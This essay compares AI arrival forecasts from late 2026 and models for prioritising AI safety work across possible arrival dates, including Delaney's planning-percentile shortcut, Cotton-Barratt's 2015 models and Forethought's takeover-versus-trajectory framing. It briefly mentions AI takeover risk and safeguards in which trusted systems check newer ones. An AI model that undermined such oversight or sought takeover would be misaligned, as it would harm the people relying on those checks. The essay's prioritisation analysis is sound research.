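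How well quick work transfers to scenarios where AI comes late matters most to someone with Ord's forecast. If quick work loses half its value in those scenarios, and early scenarios have no extra leverage, the book is the better choice even if it is only three-quarters as effective as the quick work. On Greenblatt's forecast, the book needs to be more effective than the quick work in every column. Accepting the better-futures counterargument wouldn't change that by itself. If early leverage were only half of late leverage and quick work transferred fully, the book would still need to be 1.5 times as effective as the quick work.

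### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Both sets of numbers date from early 2026, and forecasts moved substantially both before and after that. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that full automation of AI research within three years looked roughly half as likely as it had at the start of the year. In spring 2026 he nearly doubled his estimate for the end of 2028, which raises the break-even multiplier for a project due at that date from 1.18 to about 1.4.

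Greenblatt's spring revision was based mainly on AI's performance on software tasks whose results are easy to check. As Redwood Research explained, an AI can write its own tests for such a task and keep correcting its mistakes, and Greenblatt had seen AI complete projects that would take a person months or years. The main evidence against the revision was AI's poor judgement. At the rate of progress then, AI seemed at least several years from matching the best researchers at choosing which experiments to run.

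Kokotajlo revised his forecast in steps. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Then METR published its findings on the speed of research at Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this a probability of less than 4%.

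Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the doubling of overall progress METR found implies a much larger effect on researchers' labour. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If only the algorithms are speeding up, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, AI must be multiplying researchers' labour by the square of that figure, or about 4 to 9. Researchers also make the easy discoveries first, so Cotra's rough guess for today's multiplier is 10. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12.

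The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast even more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) went from expecting superintelligence in "at least the better part of a decade" to expecting AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Besides METR's findings, Patel relies on AI's rapid success with well-defined math problems. Ord had recently written that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI companies need methods that work far more than they need new theory.

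Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10–20% chance that AI will set off an intelligence explosion within three years, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself through many orders of magnitude with a fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil thinks the evidence so far doesn't justify much confidence that it could.

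Other recent forecasts fall between these two or are shorter. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Christiano's figure for a more extreme event.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
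|---|---|---|
| Ord, early 2026 | Transformative AI | 20% within 5 years, median 2038 |
| Greenblatt, early 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 25% within 2.5 years, 50% within 5 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year |
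| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

An author who starts a five-year book in December 2026 faces a larger discount than Ord did. Under the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, the break-even multiplier is at least 1.5 to 2.9, even if AI has no chance of arriving between 2028 and the end of 2031. Erdil's figures give about 1.4, assuming that his 20% chance before 2029 rises evenly to 50% in 2040 and that both numbers refer to the same event. Ord used Erdil as an example of someone with long timelines, yet Erdil's forecast now implies a larger discount for the book than Ord's own forecast did.

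Ord advises averaging the experts, which means averaging their probabilities. Suppose one forecast gives a 28% chance of AI by the end of 2031 and another gives 70%. The average is 49%, so the book needs a multiplier of about 2. Averaging the two multipliers, 1.4 and 3.3, would give almost 2.4 and overstate the discount.

The new forecasts warrant some caution. METR's report was the biggest single influence on Lifland and colleagues and also part of Patel's case, so their agreement counts for less than that of two independent judgements would. Cotra notes that METR withheld most of the evidence it found most informative. The forecasts from Lifland and colleagues and from Christiano also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. A planner who accepts a 50% chance of AI before 2028 on that condition, but sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would push it past that date, should use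 40%.

Mowshowitz warns against plans that would take too long if the crucial events come in 2027, and against plans that expect those events in 2027 and have no fallback if they come later. A five-year book is the first kind of plan, though an author who can publish the main arguments early as essays would lose less than these multipliers suggest.

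## Planning for one early date: Delaney's 30th percentile

The degree and book calculations need a full forecast and several guesses about leverage. Oscar Delaney's shortcut is to plan mainly for the date by which you think AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. In Greenblatt's early-2026 forecast, that date is about three years away and the median is five. In Ord's, it is about seven years away and the median is twelve.

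Delaney lists reasons to favour early scenarios and to favour late ones, and finds the case for early ones "a bit stronger". Kokotajlo had asked forum readers for such reasons in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* (2020), and said he was very unsure which mattered most.

### Reasons for an earlier or later date

Neglectedness and predictability favour early scenarios, as Levin and Greenblatt also argue. Delaney gives an example of a scenario that is hard to plan for, in which AI comes from something other than large language models after a long slump in the industry. Suppose each year brings a 10% chance of a change that makes today's plan useless. A plan for AI in 3 years then has a 73% chance of still fitting when AI arrives, compared with 28% for a plan for AI in 12 years. That gives the early plan 2.6 times the leverage, but only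 for work that depends on details such as the type of AI or the state of the industry, because a researcher's general skills go out of date more slowly.

Delaney calls another reason "firefighting". Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely may still think it quite likely if AI comes unusually soon. The median catastrophe might then happen in a scenario around the 20th percentile of the forecast. This requires the earliest fifth of scenarios to be four times as dangerous on average as the rest. For example, the risk could be 20% in the earliest fifth and 5% in the rest, which makes 8% overall. Nobody who puts the overall risk above 40% can hold this view, because the earliest fifth would need a risk of more than 100%.

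People who expect a catastrophe may instead favour late scenarios, because they think early ones are nearly hopeless and extra work achieves most where success is within reach (the S-shaped success curve). Two people with the same timeline distribution can therefore plan for different dates if they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

High risk in early scenarios also doesn't guarantee that work can reduce it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* predicts that AI will improve faster after an early arrival, which would weaken safeguards that rely on older, trusted systems to check newer ones. For someone who builds those safeguards, early scenarios are more dangerous but harder to improve.

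Some work has to happen in sequence, which favours late scenarios. Delaney's examples are movement building and perhaps some international agreements. Forethought's example is supporting candidates for state office, who need years to rise to more influential posts.

Research may be a partial exception. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) argues that even a very incomplete research agenda is useful if AI comes early, because people can direct AIs to continue it. A reader replied that short timelines must still reduce the value of such research somewhat. Nesov's argument doesn't easily apply to a treaty or a movement, where the slow part is winning people's trust.

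The last reason is political. If the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI safety rules, those advocates will have more leverage over US regulation if AI arrives after Trump leaves office. Greenblatt's 30th percentile, counted from March 2026, falls in early 2029, almost exactly when the next president takes over, so a planner who knows only that date can't tell which administration to prepare for.

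### How fast leverage has to fall

Delaney gives no formula for the 30th percentile, but we can work out what would justify it if we assume that the right planning date has half the priority weight on earlier arrivals and half on later ones. Leverage here means everything other than a scenario's probability that makes work in that scenario more or less valuable.

Suppose the waiting time *t* has a lognormal distribution, so that its logarithm, *x*, follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose also that leverage is proportional to 1/t^a. If *a* is 1, AI arriving in ten years offers half the leverage of AI arriving in five. If *a* is 0, leverage is the same for every date.

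The bell curve is proportional to exp(−(x − μ)² ÷ 2σ²), and leverage is proportional to exp(−ax). Multiplying the two adds their exponents, and completing the square gives

−(x − μ)² ÷ 2σ² − ax = −(x − (μ − aσ²))² ÷ 2σ² + constant

The weighted curve is therefore another lognormal of the same width, with its centre moved from μ to μ − aσ². *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010) proves this for a curve weighted by *t* itself. Hegyi's *Asymptotic multiplicity scaling*, a paper on particle collisions, gives the rule for higher powers, where each extra power of *t* moves the centre up by σ². Dividing by a power of *t* moves the centre down.

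The new centre is aσ² below the old one, which is *aσ* times the curve's width. The weighted median therefore falls at this percentile of the original forecast:

percentile = Φ(−aσ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Since Φ(−0.52) is 0.30, the 30th percentile is right when *aσ* is about 0.52.

Greenblatt's forecast, in his reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines*, reaches 25% at 2.5 years and 50% at 5 years. A lognormal fitted to those figures has a σ of ln 2 ÷ 0.674 = 1.03. For someone with that forecast, using Delaney's shortcut means assuming that *a* is about 0.5, so leverage halves when the wait is four times as long.

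Levin's multipliers in *Timelines to what?* fall faster, from 3 for scenarios averaging a little over a year away to 1 for those averaging about six and a half years away. This makes *a* about 0.67, so the planning date is the 25th percentile when σ is 1. If leverage is inversely proportional to the wait, *a* is 1 and the planning date is the 16th percentile with the same σ.

The table gives the planning date for a forecast with a median of ten years. The bottom row is for someone whose leverage grows with time.

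| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 31st percentile, 7.8 years | 16th, 3.7 years | 7th, 1.1 years |
| a = 0.5 | 40th, 8.8 years | 31st, 6.1 years | 23rd, 3.2 years |
| a = −0.5 | 60th, 11.3 years | 69th, 16.5 years | 77th, 30.8 years |

When leverage falls with time, a wider forecast moves the planning date to an earlier percentile. This is because a wider forecast makes both very short and very long waits more likely, and the short ones count for more. Delaney agrees with Ord that forecasts should be wide, but a fixed 30th percentile doesn't adjust for that width. Ord's 80% interval of 3 to 100 years implies a σ of about 1.4, so if *a* is 0.5, the right percentile is the 25th.

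The formula is least believable for very short waits. With an *a* of 1, AI arriving next month would offer 60 times the leverage of AI arriving in five years, but hardly anyone could do much in a month. On Greenblatt's forecast, an *a* of 1 puts the planning date at the 15th percentile. Setting leverage to zero for the first year moves it to the 26th, close to Delaney's 30th. The shortcut could therefore be about right even if leverage falls twice as fast as the simple formula implies.

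Very short waits have become a more pressing problem since early 2026. The middle of the November range from Lifland and colleagues is a 50% chance of arrival before 2028. A lognormal curve with that median and a σ of 1 has its 30th percentile in July 2027, less than eight months away. Real forecasts also aren't exactly lognormal, and other curves with the same median can give quite different percentiles.

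### Different dates for different careers

Many people who work on AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence in ten years than now. For them, *a* may be close to zero or negative, in which case the formula gives the median or a later date. Delaney says people in AI companies and key government posts should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all have the same forecast.

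Similarly, Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably have the most leverage over takeover risk if AI comes soon. Funders do better with more time, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a hurry.

A first-year university student works through such a choice in *planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*. The student can sprint into technical research or stay at university and build foundations. Sprinting achieves 5 units of impact if timelines are short and 2 if they are medium, while staying achieves 0 and 50. If short and medium timelines are equally likely, the expected impact is 3.5 units for sprinting and 25 for staying. Sprinting is better only if the student is at least about 91% confident in short timelines.

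At equal odds, the 30th percentile falls in the short scenario, where sprinting wins 5 to 0. A student who followed the shortcut would therefore pick the option with a seventh of the other's expected value. The student calls the numbers made up, and the 50 is probably generous, since it has to average in students whose plans come to nothing. But at equal odds, the two options would tie only if it fell to 7.

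### The option to switch

Delaney also argues that moving from short-timeline plans to long-timeline ones is easier than the reverse. If AI hasn't come by 2028, someone who prepared for that date can start on slower work then. Someone who prepares for 2040 needs a warning to switch in time and, if Ord is right, may not get one.

Economists call the value of keeping a choice open its option value. McDonald and Siegel showed that a firm shouldn't invest as soon as the benefits exceed the costs, because waiting also has value. In their simulations, it could be best to wait until the benefits were twice the costs. A slow plan that is hard to reverse resembles such an investment, and quick work can produce something useful during the wait.

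An invented example with two periods shows how this can change a choice. AI arrives at the end of the first period with probability 0.4 and otherwise at the end of the second. The short-timeline plan is worth 10 if AI arrives early and 4 if it arrives late. The long-timeline plan is worth 0 if early and 12 if late.

| Plan | Slow work can start late (worth 9) | Slow work can't be hurried (worth 5) |
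|---|---|---|
| Short plan throughout | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Long plan throughout | 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Short plan, then switch | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 9 = 9.4 | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.0 |

The long plan is better for a planner who can choose only once. But if switching after the first period loses only a quarter of the long plan's value, starting with the short plan and then switching is much better. If the slow work is a movement that needs both periods to grow, a late start may be worth only 5, and starting it immediately is better. Switching later and starting the long plan immediately are equally good when a late start keeps 44% of the long plan's value. Retraining, moving and rebuilding contacts all reduce the share that a late start keeps.

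Delaney makes this exception for community building, and Forethought likewise says that people can't put off all long-timeline work without losing something. Models of commercial investment support the exception, though they can't show how large the effect is for a career. Maoz's *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (2008) finds that uncertainty discourages investment in quick projects but can encourage it, up to a point, in projects that take long enough. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* finds that uncertainty can even lead firms to invest slightly earlier.

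The 30th percentile doesn't account for any of this. In the example it falls in the early scenario, so someone planning for that date would choose the short plan whether or not the slow work can wait. If the chance of early arrival were 25%, it would fall in the late scenario, and they would choose the long plan, which would be worth 9. Starting with the short plan and then switching would still be slightly better, at 9.25, if starting the long plan late was worth 9.

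### When no single date works

A single date is most misleading when the best projects are suited to opposite ends of the forecast. Suppose AI has a 25% chance of arriving early, 35% in a middle period and 40% late. One project is worth 10 if AI comes early, another is worth 10 if it comes late, and a third is worth 5 if it comes in the middle period. Each is worth 1 otherwise. The 30th percentile is in the middle period, where the third project is best. But its expected value is 2.4, compared with 3.25 for the early project and 4.6 for the late one.

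Delaney calls the shortcut "very simplistic" and says that in theory people should consider their impact in every timeline, weighted by how likely each timeline is. Delaney also suggests measuring how much of the AI safety field's effort currently goes to each timeline.

A reader of the post proposed a table with a row for each kind of work, a column for each range of arrival dates, and a rough rating of leverage in each cell. Work with high leverage in every column would be a good choice for someone very uncertain, and comparing the ratings with current effort would show what the field neglects. Remarks by Delaney and Forethought already fill in part of it:

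| Work | Where it is most useful | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Policy work inside AI companies | Very short timelines | Delaney |
| Detailed plans using today's safety techniques | Short | Forethought |
| US government policy | Nearly all | Delaney |
| Policy in middle powers and within China | Medium and long | Delaney |
| Outreach to school and university students | Medium and long | Forethought |

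The reader thought ratings of high, medium and low might be enough, since precise numbers would be very hard to get. Such ratings would help people find work that is useful across many timelines, but they wouldn't settle the student's choice. That choice depends on whether staying at university is worth 3 times or 25 times as much as sprinting in the medium scenario, and a table could rate staying "high" in either case.

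## AI soon or AI later: Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model

Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report uses two models to compare work aimed at scenarios where AI arrives soon with work aimed at scenarios where it arrives later. Unlike Delaney's shortcut, which picks a date without estimating leverage, the report calculates leverage from the amount of work each scenario will receive. The two models gave opposite answers when researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the inputs.

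### Early work and late work

The report builds on Ord's 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, on when an hour of work does the most good. One reason to wait is nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later learn that regulation mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway.

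Four other effects favour working early:

- **Course setting:** if a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner saves more wasted effort.
- **Self-improvement:** a degree or a better-run organisation pays off for longer if it comes first.
- **Growth:** money and movements can compound. Ord thinks an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work.
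- **Serial depth:** some research has stages that people can't do in parallel, so it needs an early start. Ord is least sure of this effect, since examples from business suggest a head start of a couple of years at most.

Ord concludes that people should mostly do course setting, self-improvement and growth first and leave direct research on specific risks for later. In a survey of 174 experts at the time, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and for leading AI researchers it was 2050. With that much time left, Ord thought specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while growth work might be worth ten times as much. Some early research is still useful, for example to find out whether a risk is credible or to win academic respect for the subject, but Ord counts those benefits as course setting and growth.

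Cotton-Barratt adds uncertainty about when AI will arrive. Only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives in ten years, whereas many others will have time to prepare for a later arrival. This is a reason to do some direct research early, even if AI will probably arrive later.

### Logarithmic returns

To turn this into a number, the model needs a rule for how the chance of solving a problem rises with the work people put in. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* derives one from ignorance. Suppose people solve a problem once they have spent *D* units of resources on it, and not before, but nobody knows *D* even to the nearest factor of ten. A simple way to represent this is to make *D* equally likely to fall within any doubling between a lowest plausible value *x* and a highest plausible value *y*. After *z* units of work,

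chance of success = ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

The slope of that curve is the value of one more unit:

extra chance per unit = 1 ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ x))

If the difficulty lies somewhere between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, each doubling of effort adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. One more researcher-year adds 0.29 points when the total is 50 and 0.029 points when it is 500. The value of extra work is therefore proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is total work on the problem. A Pareto distribution, another common way to model ignorance about difficulty, also gives a value inversely proportional to the work already done.

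The relevant total is all the work, past and future, that the problem will receive before people need a solution. An early researcher can't take full credit for an easy discovery, because someone else would probably have made it later.

There is some evidence that whole fields have logarithmic returns. In an essay on research fields, Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the US has risen roughly linearly while the resources spent on finding them have grown exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, although other causes may also have contributed.

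### The direct-value model

Cotton-Barratt defines *S* as the AI safety problem if roughly human-level general AI first arrives within 20 years of 2015 (by 2035), and *L* as the problem if it first arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015 (2035 to 2085). The comparison leaves out later arrivals, for which work in 2015 would probably matter less.

Extra work on either problem is worth *p*, the probability of facing it, times the chance that the work solves it. With logarithmic returns, that chance is proportional to n/r, where *n* measures how relevant work done now will turn out to be. Dividing one value by the other gives

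v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The resources term has *L* in the numerator because each extra unit of work achieves less on a problem that receives more work. The institute's researchers estimated these three ratios and a fourth, which the second model uses.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of a soon arrival against a later one | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
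| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of today's work to each problem | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total work each problem will receive if it turns out to be the real one | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work already done on each problem | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the soon problem is about three times as valuable.

In the priority weight, *p* is the probability and n/r is the leverage. The model has no separate term for importance because it assumes that averting a catastrophe is equally valuable whenever it would have happened. At the median estimates, the soon problem has 15 times the leverage of the later one, so it deserves more work as long as it is at least a fifteenth as likely. Levin's highest multiplier for early scenarios was only 3, but Levin compared periods a few years apart.

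The full model has one more term, for how widely each problem's difficulty might range. If one problem's difficulty spans six orders of magnitude and the other's spans three, the term changes the answer by only a factor of two, so the simple version omits it.

The model compares whole areas of work, so someone still has to find a good project within the chosen area. When a reader of *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time* asked what work on the AI-soon problem would look like, Cotton-Barratt suggested studying the most plausible designs for advanced AI, working on containment, and collecting good data on human values, but conceded that all of this might turn out to be useless.

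### When work attracts more work

The direct-value model assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt doubts this and builds a second model, which assumes that work on each problem grows exponentially because earlier work attracts more.

Let *h* be the work already done on a problem. One extra unit raises the total by a fraction 1/h, and under exponential growth the total stays higher by that same fraction until AI arrives. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same chance of success whether the total is large or small. The arrival date therefore drops out, and

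v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The medians now give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Extra work on the later problem is therefore about 1.5 times as valuable as extra work on the earlier one, so the ranking reverses.

The reversal happens mainly because work on the later problem has more time to grow. In this model, one unit of work today becomes r/h units by the time AI arrives. If people have done 10 researcher-years of work so far and will have done 1,000 by then, one extra researcher-year now becomes 100. This is the same multiple as in Ord's remark about movement building. On the median estimates, the multiple is about 3.3 times as large for the later problem (10 ÷ 3).

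The growth model also has no nearsightedness term, which is reasonable if today's work mainly brings in people who will choose better projects later. If the newcomers instead continue what today's researchers began, the model should include the term, and the result becomes 0.66 × 1.5 = 0.99, almost exactly a tie.

Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models. The growth model favours the later problem because it assumes that growth never levels off and comes entirely from earlier work. The geometric mean of 3.3 and 0.66 is about 1.5, which fits the report's conclusion that the soon problem probably deserved more attention than it was getting. The report also concludes that people working on the later problem should choose projects largely for how well they attract more work.

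### How little the estimates settle

Multiplying the lowest estimates in the direct-value model gives 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.12, which means effort is about eight times as valuable when spent on the later problem as on the soon one. Multiplying the highest gives 1.7 × 3 × 30 = 153, which means effort is about 150 times as valuable when spent on the soon problem.

One person would have to hold every extreme view to reach either figure, so changing one input at a time is a fairer test. With the other two at their medians, the lowest probability estimate gives 2.6, the lowest relevance estimate gives 1.1, and the lowest resources estimate gives 0.46. Only the lowest resources estimate reverses the answer. With probability at its median and each relevance estimate paired with each resources estimate, the soon problem leads in 19 of the 25 combinations.

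The growth model's result is less robust, because two of the five estimates of past work, 6.5 and 10, would put the soon problem ahead in that model too.

The researchers held a discussion only before estimating the probabilities, so they might have agreed more closely on the other estimates if they had compared reasons. Cotton-Barratt thought this would be fairly easy, and worthwhile because replacing one person's figures with another's could turn a clear win for one problem into a clear win for the other. The report still concludes from the models that neither problem beats the other by several orders of magnitude. An unusually good project on one is therefore often better than a typical project on the other.

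### Averaging the ratios

For a planner who is unsure about the inputs, the right comparison is the expected value of soon work divided by the expected value of later work. Cotton-Barratt warns in a footnote against working out v(S)/v(L) for each possibility and averaging the results, which can give a very different answer.

Suppose the soon problem will receive 100 researcher-years, and the later one will receive either 100 or 1,900, with equal probability. The ratio r(L)/r(S) is then either 1 or 19, with an average of 10. This is the same as the researchers' median, so the answer again appears to be 3.3.

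But the value of an extra year depends on 1/r. For the later problem, 1/r is 0.01 in one case and about 0.0005 in the other, which averages 0.0053. For the soon problem, it is 0.01. The correct resources term is therefore 0.01 ÷ 0.0053 = 1.9, and the model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 1.9 = 0.63. Work on the later problem is now better, because there is an even chance that the field stays small and each extra person matters a great deal. Uncertainty about how much work the soon problem will receive makes soon work more valuable instead.

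The researchers' estimates have the same problem. Their five figures for r(L)/r(S) average 13.3, but averaging the inverse ratios, r(S)/r(L), and inverting the result gives 4.6. If the researchers agree about the soon problem, disagree only about the later one and deserve equal trust, 4.6 is the right figure and the model's answer falls from 3.3 to 1.5. The median is 10 either way, but using it ignores the extra value of later work if the field turns out small.

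### Other rates of diminishing returns

The report admits that logarithmic returns were "doing quite a bit of work" in both models. To see how much this assumption matters, let the value of an extra unit be proportional to 1/r^η. Returns are logarithmic when η is 1, and when η is 0 an extra unit is worth the same however much work others do.

| Returns | η | Resources term | Direct-value result |
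|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Square root | 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.04 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Faster decline | 1.5 | 32 | 10.4 |

The square-root row may be the best fit for AI safety in 2015. Cotton-Barratt's essay on research fields cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors rose with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. It is unclear whether the number of first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress. If it is, the soon problem loses its threefold lead and ties with the later one.

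Square-root returns also lower the priority of the soon problem in the growth model. The arrival date no longer cancels out, because a given percentage increase now adds more when the total is larger. The result becomes 0.66 ÷ √10 = 0.21, which makes later work almost five times as valuable. On the 2015 estimates, neither model gives a planner who expects square-root returns a good reason to favour the soon problem.

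The logarithmic rule can fail more badly when people know something about the problem's structure. A comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* calls the rule essentially an ignorance prior, meaning a starting assumption for someone who knows nothing specific. Its counterexample is the COVID vaccine, where doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have supplied billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion made a real difference.

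AI safety could have a threshold of this kind. If any solution takes at least 1,000 researcher-years and the soon problem will receive only 300, a little extra work on the soon problem achieves nothing, however neglected it is. People who think early scenarios are nearly hopeless hold a version of this view.

### The same model with 2026 inputs

When the report appeared, almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to arrive after 2035 than before. The median probability ratio of 0.22 implies an 18% chance of arrival before 2035, given arrival by 2085. Cotton-Barratt suspected that fear of looking foolish was discouraging people from working on the soon problem, because anyone who spent twenty years preparing for an unlikely event would probably seem to have wasted that time.

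Forecasts have changed a lot since 2015. *Broad Timelines*, by Ord, splits Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast by presidential term. Spreading the probability evenly within each term gives about a 70% chance that AI arrives before 2035. Ord's own forecast gives roughly 37% if the chance rises evenly between his figures for five and twelve years. The table keeps the other inputs at their 2015 medians and counts any arrival after 2035 as "later", which slightly understates the case for work aimed at AI arriving soon.

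| Forecast | Chance before 2035 | p(S)/p(L) | Direct-value model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' median, 2015 | 18% | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Ord, early 2026 | 37% | 0.59 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 70% | 2.3 | 35 | 7 |

Both models now rank the soon problem higher under either forecast. The three forecasts are for somewhat different levels of AI, but Ord's and Kokotajlo's levels are at least as demanding as "roughly human-level", so their figures for that level would probably be even higher.

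This result is little help to people choosing work today, because "soon" now covers both 2027 and 2034. Cotton-Barratt placed the boundary where the best strategies seemed likely to diverge, and said others could move it without changing the model's structure. A boundary at the start of 2029 better fits the choice people now face. Kokotajlo's forecast gives odds of 28 to 72 that AI arrives before then, a ratio of 0.39. Ord's gives about 10 to 90, or 0.11.

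The resources term needs a new estimate too. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), organisations working explicitly on the risk from superintelligence spent $1.75 million in 2014 and $3.3 million in 2015. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's grants alone at $400 million in 2025 and forecasts $1 billion in 2026. Annual funding has grown so much that the work done before 2026 is small enough to ignore in a rough calculation.

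Suppose AI arrives at the end of 2028 in the soon case. In the later case, use the median of each forecast's remaining probability, which is about the start of 2033 for Kokotajlo and the end of 2040 for Ord. If yearly spending stays flat from 2026, the later problem receives 7 ÷ 3 = 2.3 times as much work on Kokotajlo's dates and 5 times as much on Ord's. If spending grows by 20% a year, the ratios are 3.5 and 20. With the relevance ratio still at 1.5, the direct-value model gives:

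| Forecast | Flat spending | Spending grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Ord, early 2026 | 0.8 | 3.3 |

Preparing for arrival before 2029 is moderately better on Kokotajlo's forecast whether or not the field keeps growing, but on Ord's forecast the answer depends on that growth. These figures are rough because they use one date per scenario. A careful planner would average 1/r over all the dates.

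The growth model now favours the later problem more strongly. The soon problem takes priority only if people have already done 2.6 times as much work on the later problem as on the soon one under Kokotajlo's forecast, or 9 times as much under Ord's. Such a ratio was conceivable in 2015. In 2014 two organisations did almost all the work on AI safety, and one of them, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed a technical agenda that AI Impacts describes as placing little emphasis on deep learning. Since then, research has moved towards existing systems. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a history of the field's research directions, records few recent milestones in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, though papers on it continue to appear.

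If past work is now split evenly between the two problems, the growth model gives 0.39 on Kokotajlo's forecast and 0.11 on Ord's. But it assumes that work on one problem doesn't help with the other, which Cotton-Barratt already considered unrealistic. Research on today's language models will also help with AI that arrives later if it is still built in a similar way.

There is also less time for growth than in 2014. A movement growing at 10% a year grows 17-fold in 30 years, threefold in 12 and 1.6-fold in five. Twelve years is the wait implied by the 2038 median that Ord repeated to Wiblin in 2026.

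Nearsightedness has probably become a stronger reason to favour early scenarios. In the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with Cotton-Barratt from the late 2010s, the interviewer expected general AI to use designs "far different from AlphaGo and Watson" and warned that years spent making deep neural networks safe could be wasted. Today's leading systems are deep neural networks, so researchers preparing for general AI to arrive early can test their ideas on systems close to it.

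AI has also given people a new reason to put off work on later scenarios. *You should delay engineering heavy research* suggests assuming that each year AI halves the coding time a project needs, so a project needing four months of coding now would need one month in two years. Its author judged about half of their own 2024 papers mistimed by this standard. The essay makes exceptions for urgent security flaws, research that others are waiting for, and projects that teach lasting skills. In Cotton-Barratt's model, faster research raises the effective amount of work the later problem will receive, which lowers the value of an hour spent on it now. One reader of the essay worried that people who save their effort for a final sprint might start it too late.

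## Arrival in 2027, 2035 or 2045: the Forethought comparison

Cotton-Barratt's model assumes that averting a catastrophe is worth the same whenever it would have happened. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill drop that assumption in their January 2026 note for Forethought. They estimate how much a person's work would achieve if AI companies fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is.

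The Forethought comparison concludes that work against AI takeover probably has the most leverage if automation is 2 to 10 years away, and that work to improve the future in other ways probably has the most if automation is more than 10 years away.

### Two kinds of impact

Takeover impact is how much someone's work reduces the risk of AI takeover, multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens. Trajectory impact is how much the work improves that future, multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens. Preventing AI-assisted coups and helping societies tell what is true both have trajectory impact.

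A footnote in *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, the newsletter version of the note, gives the sum as a formula. With slightly simpler symbols, it is

gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding takeover, and K is the value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript 0 means without the work and 1 means with it. K runs from 0, the value of a future after AI takeover, to 1, the value of the best achievable future. If the work raises P from 60% to 61% and K from 0.25 to 0.26, the takeover impact is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 and the trajectory impact is 0.61 × 0.01 = 0.0061.

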